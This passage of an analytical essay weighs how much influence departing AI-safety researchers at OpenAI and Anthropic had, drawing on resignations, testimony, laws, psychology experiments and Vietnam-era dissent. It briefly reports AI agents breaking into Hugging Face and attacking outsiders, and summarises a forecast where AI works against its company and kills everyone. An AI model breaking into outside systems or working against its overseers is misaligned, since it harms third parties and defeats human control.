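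The companies have also shown that a short stop is possible. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. It kept its place at the frontier, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Two weeks is far shorter than the year Priya asked for, but it is as long as the stop she first requested.

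## What do leavers say they achieved, inside and after leaving?

Few of the people who left OpenAI describe their time there as wasted. Leike's team did research that now shapes nearly every chatbot, and Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell both wrote gratefully about the company when they left. Several former employees have since tried to influence laws, auditors and public opinion. That work could have a wider effect than changing a launch date, but it is harder to tell what difference any one person made.

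### Safety research that became part of the product

The most widely used safety work is training on human feedback. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use thousands of these choices to train a model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, worked with Leike, Amodei and others to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, because a good backflip is easy for people to recognize but hard to define with a formula. The training used about 900 human choices.

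Leike's team later used the method to train InstructGPT. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way, and its competitors adopted the method too.

This clearly counts as realised influence, because anyone can trace the idea from a safety team's paper to a product. But the method made the models more useful to customers, so OpenAI didn't have to give up a launch or any revenue to accept it. This example therefore provides little evidence about what happens when safety and sales conflict. The method also helped make ChatGPT a success, which probably sped up the race that some of the method's inventors now want to slow down.

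In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage writes that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He says they also led work on the first several system cards, the kind of safety report that David Robinson later wrote. The teams also published research on regulating advanced AI and controlling the chips it needs.

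Brundage is judging his own teams, but OpenAI kept producing the reports after he left, though sometimes late. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues at Google had already proposed similar reports, called model cards, in 2018. California has since made a version of this voluntary practice compulsory for the largest developers, and most safety staff can't say the same of anything they started. Brundage is vaguer about his last job, as an adviser. He says he told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do to prepare for AGI, but he doesn't say how much of it they did.

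Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety rules for outside developers who used OpenAI's models, then moved to Brundage's policy research team. In her farewell note to colleagues, she listed work on tests for dangerous abilities, governing AI agents, and digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences). She was glad that OpenAI had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that matters if AI transforms the world.

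People tend to be polite in leaving notes, so Campbell's thanks may be slightly overstated. But OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to pay for research on digital sentience, so its support for that research is better evidence of goodwill than its use of human feedback. The support did not last, and Campbell wrote that it broke her heart a little that she could no longer see a place for this work at the company. She also wrote that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her. Her more critical testimony in 2026 is consistent with the note, in which she had already reminded colleagues that the mission was "not simply to 'build AGI'".

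### The plan to make governments compete

In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race over AI. He suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley says Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

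According to the New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi, Brockman proposed that OpenAI play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects itself and all of them end up worse off. He said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". If China gave OpenAI $1 billion, for example, the United States would have to pay too or risk falling behind, and Russia would then face the same choice, even though all three might have preferred that nobody paid.

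Hedley was aghast and hoped the executives would drop what they called the "countries plan". Instead they seemed to get more excited about it, and they discussed it with at least one potential donor. They abandoned it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of war.

OpenAI and Brockman deny that the plan was serious. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company's reply that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level". The New Yorker relied on documents from the time as well as people's memories, and a plan that executives have taken to a donor is more than a passing remark. But the documents can't prove why the executives gave it up. They may have had second thoughts, or the donor may have disliked it. And if the plan was as half-hearted as OpenAI claims,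 the staff stopped something that the executives would soon have dropped anyway.

If Hedley is right, the threat to leave worked where his argument had failed. This reflects poorly on the executives, but it isn't very surprising. Hedley was asking them to accept a prediction about how governments would behave years later, which they could sincerely doubt. It was much harder to doubt that they would miss an engineer who left the next month.

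Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree, but that nothing much changed.

Threatening to resign doesn't always give safety staff leverage. OpenAI was a small nonprofit in 2017. If five people leave a staff of 60, the company loses a twelfth of its workforce, but a company of 6,000 can replace them fairly easily. Meeting the 2017 demand also cost OpenAI little, because it had not yet received any money from the plan. In 2024, a fifth of its compute was a much more expensive demand. The threat also has to come before the resignation. Most people who left in 2024 resigned first and explained afterwards, when they had nothing left to withhold.

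### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and 11 other current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The letter explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet against any law. It asked companies for four things:

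- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms 12 days before the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign them and Vox's reporting deserve more credit for that change than the letter.

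The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He also warned about the effect on people who stayed: "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings". If a product manager expects a safety researcher to publish the launch plan, the manager will stop sending it, and the researcher will lose the chance to improve the launch. But the letter allowed such disclosures only if the proper channels had failed, so a company could have avoided most of the danger by providing channels that worked.

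California later adopted part of the idea in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These provisions closely match the gap described in the letter. But the law covers reports to the authorities and within the company, and does not give employees a right to take secrets to the press. It also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it might not protect someone like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, or Zoë Hitzig, an economist.

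California's legislature was already debating SB 1047, the earlier safety bill, when the letter came out, so the letter can't have started this effort. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. The 13 signatories probably made the case for protection easier to understand by giving legislators real people to cite, but nobody can say whether the 2025 law would have been different without them.

### A forecast and an auditing institute

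In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how the next few years might go. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and progress becomes so fast that its staff can no longer properly check what the systems are doing. In one ending the company slows down and regains control, and in the other it keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone.

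In the scenario *AI 2027*, an employee plays a decisive part by leaking a memo in October 2027 with evidence that the newest AI is working against the company. The public is furious, the government steps in, and a small committee then has to choose between slowing down and racing on. The plot probably reflects the experience of co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up on changing OpenAI from inside.

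US Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the forecast. Vance didn't announce any policy because of it, though, and its central idea, that AI could speed up AI research, is decades older than Kokotajlo's version. Kokotajlo seems to have added dates and scenes that a busy politician could remember. If he was right about how OpenAI treated research on the risks of AGI, he would have had trouble publishing them while he worked there.

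Brundage chose a narrower subject and wanted to find ways for an AI company to prove that it was being safe without giving away its secrets. He argued in his leaving essay that AI companies cut corners partly because they assume their competitors will, and cannot check whether this is true. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which develops standards for outside audits but does not carry out audits itself. It proposed several levels of assurance, from a brief test by outsiders up to checks strong enough for rival countries to rely on.

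Companies moved in this direction later that year. When Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, Altman replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Brundage had spent two years arguing for something similar, but so had outside testers such as METR. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company, which gave everyone a reason to want better checks. Brundage's work probably made the audits easier to design once the companies had decided to accept them.

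### Before and after Coxon's resignation

The calls to slow AI development in September 2026 are the largest change that anyone has linked to a leaver. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and four days later the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* mentioned the resignation directly after Amodei's appeal, and many readers will have concluded that the resignation led to the appeal, but the timeline before 8 September complicates that explanation.

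| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic proposes that the AI industry slow down together |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for a way to pace AI development |
| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
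| By 13 October | Six AI companies have signed a White House accord |

Anthropic's June proposal and the accord both appear in headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The July letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down alone, because each was under intense pressure from its competitors. John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024, said he wanted the labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

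Amodei signed the request, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so it would be misleading to call it a staff revolt. Two other signatories, Leike and Clark, had left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, and they signed the same request as the executives who had stayed at OpenAI.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the concerns behind the letter. If so, the signatories may share the credit for that decision. But the companies paused to investigate their own models' attacks on outsiders, and they would probably have done so without the letter.

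Coxon reached far more people than any earlier leaver. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's 2024 resignation post and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts Coxon's at 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times Leike's. View counts don't measure the quality of a warning, and Leike knew much more than Coxon about how a safety team gets its resources.

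By September the audience had changed. Polls found that more than 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 77% worried that data centres would raise the price of electricity. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whether or not it is true. On this view luck played a part, because an early post by the right account can start a cascade. Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon also had the support of several safety researchers still at Anthropic, who publicly confirmed what he had written. This made him hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee.

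Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act.

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause but had not joined the industry's more recent calls to slow down. An hour after the essay appeared, he wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis that evening. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have seen this as their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else would set.

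The executives date their change of mind to before Coxon's post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing as a main topic "in recent weeks". Both had a reason to say so, since no chief executive wants to look as if a junior researcher pressured him into acting. But Anthropic's June proposal and Amodei's signature in July support Amodei's account. Altman also announced that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan's article of 9 September reported that the sale was already slipping towards the next year, so the delay was probably not a concession prompted by that week's events.

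Coxon probably affected the appeal's timing and how many people noticed it more than its content. Without him, Amodei might have published much the same essay in October to a smaller audience, and Musk might have ignored it. That would still be a considerable effect for someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but it isn't yet realised influence in the strict sense, because no company decision is clearly connected to him. The appeal was vague about what a slower pace meant, and ABC News warned in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting it into practice would be harder. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, included a section on steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A later headline in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported accusations that the company was being reckless as it sold shares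 to the public.

### Small changes inside, large ones outside

Saunders can point to the sentence he and his colleagues got into OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but hardly anyone outside the company would have known about it if he hadn't left and written an essay. Millions of people know what Coxon did, but he can't identify anything in a company's rules that he got added.

The same would be true of Priya, the tester in the earlier example. If she persuades the head of product to add a filter, the launch records will show that she asked on Thursday and the team built it the next week, but the public will never hear of the harm it prevented. If she resigns and writes an essay that ten million people read, and a law requiring filters passes two years later, dozens of campaigners, officials and other former employees will have worked for the law too. Even she won't know whether she was essential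 or made no difference.

People are therefore tempted to overrate the kind of influence they chose. Those who stay remember the filter and forget the launches they couldn't change, while those who leave remember the millions of readers.

### Departures that left fewer people behind

Many departures had no visible effect on the company except that it had fewer safety staff afterwards. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team and moved its members elsewhere. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that this news was buried in his announcement. Campbell soon left as well, citing Brundage's departure and the end of the team. Brundage had arranged for Achiam's new Mission Alignment team to take over some of the projects, but by July 2026 that team and Achiam were gone too.

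OpenAI might have closed the team even if Brundage had stayed, and he may have left partly because he expected the closure. But his departure didn't persuade the company to replace him with someone of the same standing. Sharma's letter had no greater visible effect at Anthropic, but he hadn't asked for any specific change that the company could have agreed to.

A resignation also removes someone who might have had influence later. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring in 2026 could do so only because they still worked there and could see the problem. Executives dismissed their warning, but their emails later gave Congress material for questions. If they had resigned a year earlier, perhaps nobody would have written the warning.

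Brundage didn't want others to leave OpenAI just because he had. In the essay explaining his departure, he wrote that working there was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, especially in safety or security. He made an exception for some policy research, but outsiders can't fix a model's safeguards before a launch. He also wrote that because the law left so many decisions to the company, it mattered even more that staff did their jobs carefully.

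## How much of the reported gap is real, and what explains it?

Most of the evidence about influence inside AI companies comes from people who resigned or lost their jobs, which is a reason to be careful with it. Some of the pressures on them would make their accounts of a company too harsh, and others would make them too favorable.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who are happy with a job when they leave it rarely publish an essay about it. Suppose 30 safety researchers leave a company and 10 of them are dissatisfied. If 6 of those 10 go public and only 2 of the other 20 do, three-quarters of the public statements will be complaints, even though only a third of the group was dissatisfied.

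OpenAI's exit terms had the opposite effect until May 2024. If the threat of losing their equity had silenced 5 of the 6 critics, only one of the three remaining statements would have been a complaint. Public statements from the same 30 people could therefore be mostly complaints or mostly positive, depending on the exit terms they had signed.

Since OpenAI dropped the terms, critics have probably been overrepresented among the people who speak, so counting critical essays is a poor way to estimate how many safety staff were unhappy. But happier colleagues keeping quiet would not make any particular account, such as Rosie Campbell's of the India test, less accurate.

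Even people who know the departed researchers well disagree about why they left. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a careless AI company where only ten employees took the risk of misaligned AI seriously, and asked what they could usefully do. In the online discussion that followed, someone asked whether this meant fewer safety researchers should quit in protest.

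Shlegeris, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, replied that he had talked to many people who had left. He thought most of them had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic thought that only one or two people had quit to protest against poor safety policies. Another commenter counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, and named Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Steven Adler, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher there, to which someone else added Campbell.

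Ngo then wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason for his own departure, but that bad safety policies were not. If they had been, he wrote, he would have tried harder to find out what security measures the company had and would have made specific objections before he left.

So both counts may be right, since one covers people who left because of a policy and the other covers people who criticised the company when they left. Ngo's answer also helps explain why so many departing researchers are vague, because someone who quits over lost trust in their bosses has little reason to collect evidence about particular decisions first.

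### Hindsight and self-interest

Hindsight can distort what departed researchers say they originally expected. After a disappointment, people often feel that they saw it coming, so they may remember lower hopes than they had and understate the gap. They may also exaggerate their early hopes, because a resignation makes a better story if the person started out full of trust. Kokotajlo described his "substantial hope" for OpenAI only after he had quit, so his memory could be off in either direction.

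Jan Leike described his hopes to two interviewers in the summer of 2023, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on his memory. Few other departed researchers left such a record, which makes the compute pledge the best case for comparing what a researcher hoped for with what he later reported.

Leaving can also change how people judge the work. One forum writer described a friend at OpenAI who had thought hard about their alignment work and concluded that it was worthwhile. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. Perhaps being outside the company helped the friend judge it more clearly, or perhaps they had adopted the opinions of new colleagues.

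But people do not always become harsher with time. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites an Atlantic article reporting that Mira Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". In court in 2026, she said her problem with Altman was the chaos he created, not safety. The later statement is milder, though she may have meant much the same thing both times.

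Several former employees had something to gain from criticising OpenAI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Leike joined it the same month he left OpenAI. Elon Musk's lawyers chose Campbell as a witness because they expected her evidence to help Musk, who owned another rival.

None of this settles whether they were telling the truth. Leike's complaint about compute matches what half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) within days of his making it. Campbell conceded under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, although TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that she called this a "speculative opinion". A witness who was only trying to please the side that called her would have avoided saying it. Other testimony also reflected poorly on Musk's own attitude to safety.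 According to KTVU, one OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

Others spoke against their own financial interests. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk, and Ilya Sutskever testified against the management of a company in which he held a stake worth about $7 billion. The companies have interests too, because OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell shares to the public and neither would like investors to think that it ignores its safety staff.

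### What the people who stayed might know

Departed researchers are less able to rebut the suspicion that they never heard about safety staff's successes. If a tester persuades a product team to delay a model's release by a week, even a colleague on another team may not know. That colleague could leave the following month and sincerely report that safety staff never won anything.

Companies could easily fix this. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many delays its Safety Advisory Group recommended last year and how many the leadership accepted, without revealing anything useful to a rival. It did tell the public when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not seem to publish such figures regularly. TechCrunch reports that it declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI.

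A company might have an innocent reason for keeping quiet about a delay, since announcing it means admitting that a model was dangerous, or at least unready. Confidentiality agreements also hide failures, such as when a tester asked for a week and did not get it. We can't assume that the hidden cases resemble the published ones, but it's hard to say in which direction they differ.

### How well supported are the main claims?

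Sworn testimony and documents deserve the most weight, followed by independent accounts from several people, and then a single person's account. The number of articles about a claim is a poor guide to its reliability, because many of them repeat the same few witnesses. Quartz, for instance, reported that the Superalignment team never got its promised computing power, but its report relied on Fortune's sources. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan describes as drawing largely on published material, so it is mainly useful for finding existing evidence.

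| Claim | Best support | Kind of support | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms threatened critics' vested equity | Company papers, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms | Documents | Which executives knew |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety review | Campbell's testimony, and Microsoft's admission | Sworn testimony | How OpenAI's directors reacted |
| The board did not hear about ChatGPT before its launch | Helen Toner's testimony, partly supported by Shivon Zilis | Sworn testimony | Whether Altman meant to keep it from them |
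| Executives put off better monitoring to protect the schedule | Employees' emails, as described in the press | Documents seen at second hand | What else the executives considered |
| The Superalignment team got far less than 20% of the compute | Fortune's six sources, the New Yorker's four, and Leike's posts | Several sources, who may overlap | The exact share |
| OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o | Three anonymous people, and a preparedness team member who admitted the schedule was tight | Several sources | Whether anyone asked for a delay |
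| OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner partly for his security memo | Aschenbrenner's account | One person's word | What the company told him |
| Staff at Anthropic face pressure to set their values aside | Mrinank Sharma's letter | One person's word | Who applied the pressure, and to do what |

Even a witness under oath can be sincerely wrong or can repeat what somebody else said, as Sutskever did in much of his memo about Altman. But one person's word can be valuable evidence if it is specific enough to check, like Jasmine Wang's account of opening an executive's email.

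The reported gap is real in some cases. There is good evidence that reviews did not always happen when they should have, and that a safety team received much less compute than it had been led to expect. Much of the dispute is about why executives acted as they did, and the evidence on that is much thinner. The evidence also does not show how large the gap was for an ordinary safety researcher who never spoke to a journalist.

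### Did the companies promise more than they meant?

A company competing for scarce researchers might offer them more influence than it intends to give. OpenAI's compute pledge, which Leike later called an effective way of retaining staff, fits this explanation well. A company that meant to keep such an expensive pledge would normally work out how much it owed and when.

But a promise can also be vague because it was made in haste. The researchers would have been just as disappointed if executives had never agreed on a budget and no one had meant to mislead them.

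The explanation that companies lure researchers with false promises does not fit Jacob Coxon. He found Anthropic's safety work earnest, which was more or less what he came for, and resigned anyway.

OpenAI's compute budgets for the second half of 2023 would be strong evidence of whether the company meant its pledge. If OpenAI set aside compute for the pledge in an early budget and removed it in a later one, the company probably meant the promise and changed its mind. If no budget included that compute, the drafts of the announcement would become important, because they might show that a recruiter asked for a more impressive number or that an engineer warned that the chips did not exist.

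### Did influence depend on one patron?

Safety staff at OpenAI may have had real influence that depended on one powerful person, most obviously Sutskever. Goldman (2024) wrote that he "seemed to disappear" after Altman returned in November 2023, and most of Fortune's sources said the Superalignment team's access to compute also got worse then.

If that is right, the researchers judged their influence correctly but overestimated how long it would last. A junior member might have seen the team's requests succeed for months and concluded that the company supported the team's work, when only Sutskever did.

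But the promise that Saunders and his colleagues had argued for was still in the Preparedness Framework when OpenAI published it in December 2023, weeks after Sutskever had lost his board seat. If safety staff had lost all their influence along with him, executives could have deleted it. They may have kept it because a promise about future models required very little of them in 2023, whereas compute was an immediate expense. One of Fortune's sources also said the compute shortages began before the board crisis. If so, a sudden loss of protection can't explain how they started.

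Records of the Superalignment team's and other teams' requests for extra compute, before and after 17 November 2023, would help distinguish the effect of losing a patron from that of a chip shortage. Suppose OpenAI granted 60% of the Superalignment team's requests before that date and 20% afterwards. If the approval rate for other research teams stayed at about 60%, the loss of a patron looks like the cause. If their rate also fell to 20%, the cause was probably just a shortage of chips.

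### Did the company change after people joined?

Campbell is the best example of someone who thought the company itself had changed. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* quotes her testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021, and that people there commonly talked about AGI and safety. Over time, she said, it became more of a product company. Her expectations could have been accurate in 2021 and badly out of date by 2024.

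A safety researcher could reasonably feel that her influence had shrunk even if her team had grown and no executive cared less about safety. If 50 people in a company of 500 work on safety, they are a tenth of the staff, and most of their colleagues will know one of them. If the company grows to 4,000 and the safety staff double to 100, they make up 2.5%, and many of the new employees will have joined to sell a product.

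The explanation works less well for Amodei, because the Microsoft deal undermined his safety condition in 2019, when OpenAI was still small and mainly did research. Its need for money already outweighed a senior person's objections before it had a popular product. The explanation also works less well for people who joined after ChatGPT's success, because they should have known that OpenAI was a commercial company. Zoë Hitzig did know, and she still hoped to help it avoid the mistakes she later resigned over.

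OpenAI's record on safety is mixed. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch. An appointment isn't a change of policy, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to recruit from Anthropic for that job if it had simply stopped caring about safety.

The best test would be a list of each year's safety recommendations and their outcomes. If, for example, OpenAI's leaders accepted 8 of 10 recommendations in 2020 and 8 of 40 in 2024, the company probably changed. If they accepted only 2 of 10 in 2020, the early staff may have mistaken a friendly atmosphere for influence. The recommendations would have to be similarly hard to accept, since it's much easier to agree to a clearer warning label than to a six-month delay.

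### Did insiders mistake access for power?

A person who regularly meets the chief executive may come to think that the meetings give them power. In *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968), James Thomson described how this happened to American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, wanted to know why able people with doubts did so little to stop the war from growing.

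Part of his answer was what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable possession was a reputation for being effective, which came from training, style and connections. Officials protected it by choosing their fights. They would give way on one decision so that colleagues would still listen to them on the next, and then give way again. They also stayed in their jobs because leaving would end any chance they had of preventing a few bad things.

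Thomson's colleagues made the doubters feel at home rather than silencing them, which he called the "domestication of dissenters". George Ball, the under-secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. From time to time the others asked him to make his case, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having given him a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

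Thomson included himself in the criticism, admitting that he enjoyed feeling dignified and accepted when his boss called him his "favorite dove". The White House also used doubters to calm its critics, because the doubters understood the objections so well. In 1965 Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

Thomson had also left, so the same cautions apply to him. He wrote after the war had become a disaster, and he could only guess what his colleagues had been thinking. He also acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. Realised influence is hard to judge here too, because nobody could observe how the war would have gone without Ball's advice.

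The economist Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's article in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A believable threat to leave strengthens voice. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its most energetic critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to be heard.

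Hirschman thought that Ball's official role as a dissenter weakened him, because people who know what a dissenter will say can discount it in advance. He also pointed out that leaving an organisation does not protect a person from harm it does to everybody. A researcher who leaves OpenAI, for example, still lives in a world with OpenAI's models. The worse she thinks the danger is, the more reason she has to stay and try to reduce it, and the more easily she can excuse another compromise.

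His argument also bears on who is left to give evidence. If the most demanding people leave first, their accounts will be harsher than the average employee's. The people who remain may be satisfied, but that won't prove the leavers were wrong, because the most demanding people will already have gone.

Kokotajlo appealed to Altman in 2023 and, by Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but changed little. This fits Thomson's description quite closely. Joshua Achiam's worry that product staff would stop inviting safety people to meetings is close to the effectiveness trap, since a researcher who never says anything that might end the invitations may attend every meeting without changing anything.

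Saunders does not fit Thomson's account, because he argued openly with a senior executive and recognised how limited his success was. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks do not fit it either, because they criticised the state of alignment research in public while they worked at Anthropic. Officials in Thomson's Washington would have worried about losing their access if they had spoken out like this.

AI researchers also have better places to go than those officials did. Thomson noted that an American official who resigns, unlike a British-style minister, has no legislative seat to return to. A safety researcher who quits can often find work at a rival company or a research group. This should make the trap weaker in AI, though the equity a person gives up by leaving early is still a reason to stay.

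### Experiments on the illusion of control

Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this mistake, in which people believe they can influence a purely random outcome. In 1975 Ellen Langer offered office workers $1 lottery tickets made from cards with pictures of football players. Clark and Wohl (2021) report that 27 of them chose their own card, while the others had no choice. Langer later asked how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

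The difference could have arisen even if people didn't think their ticket was luckier. They may have liked the player on the card, or expected to feel foolish if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, tried to separate these possibilities in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on one number, and both groups bet about 21 cents.

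When a difference did appear, Klusowski and colleagues found that it came from beliefs people already held rather than the act of choosing. For example, people who believed the middle ticket was lucky took it if they could choose, and rated their chances highly. If the experimenters assigned tickets at random, most of these people got a different one and gave it a lower rating. People did feel more likely to get what they wanted when choosing really improved their chances.

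Other replications have had similar results. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts four failed attempts by Kühberger and colleagues in 1995 to reproduce this kind of effect. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues told 3,064 people that one of three boxes, each with an equal chance, held a dollar. Some people chose a box and others received one at random, and about 22% of each group then gave the boxes unequal odds. Superstitious people and people with gambling problems were more likely to make this mistake.

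Another experiment, which Nathanael Fast and colleagues published in 2009, comes closer to the situation of a powerful insider. The researchers asked some participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. Participants then predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008).

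If remembering power for a few minutes makes people feel that they control a die, years in senior meetings might make them feel that they control a company. But the memory exercise is less dependable than the die experiment suggests. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017), co-written by Adam Galinsky, who also worked on the die experiment, examined the same exercise. In a test with 97 people, recalling power raised confidence by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale among those who found it easy to remember an example, but had almost no effect on those who found it hard.

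*The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science* examined papers published from 2009 to 2012 in the journal that published Fast's paper. It tested whether their experiments had succeeded more often than their sample sizes made plausible. If each of four experiments has an even chance of detecting an effect, all four will succeed only about 6% of the time. Many perfect records in one journal therefore suggest that some failed experiments went unpublished or that something was wrong with the analysis. The audit found signs of this in 36 of 44 articles. This is a reason for caution about the journal's findings in general, but it doesn't prove that Fast's result is false.

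A related finding has held up better. In another 1975 study, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the results so that some did well at the start. Those early winners thought they were better at predicting. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022) repeated this online and found the same effect, though smaller. Early success at a company might have a similar effect. OpenAI adopted the Superalignment researchers' earlier work on human feedback, partly because it improved the product. A researcher who started with a success like that could easily overestimate the chance that the company would accept a costly request later.

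Still, games of chance are weak evidence about companies. A player has no influence over a fair die, so any mistake about it must be an overestimate. Collins points out in another post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, that people with some real influence can also underestimate it, which may be a serious error in everyday life. Safety researchers do have some influence, and the ones who quit could have been too pessimistic. Choosing to roll a die also has no downside, and people might do it because it's fun. Finally, Leike's expectations depended largely on what his employer had publicly promised, and none of these experiments tried to reproduce that.

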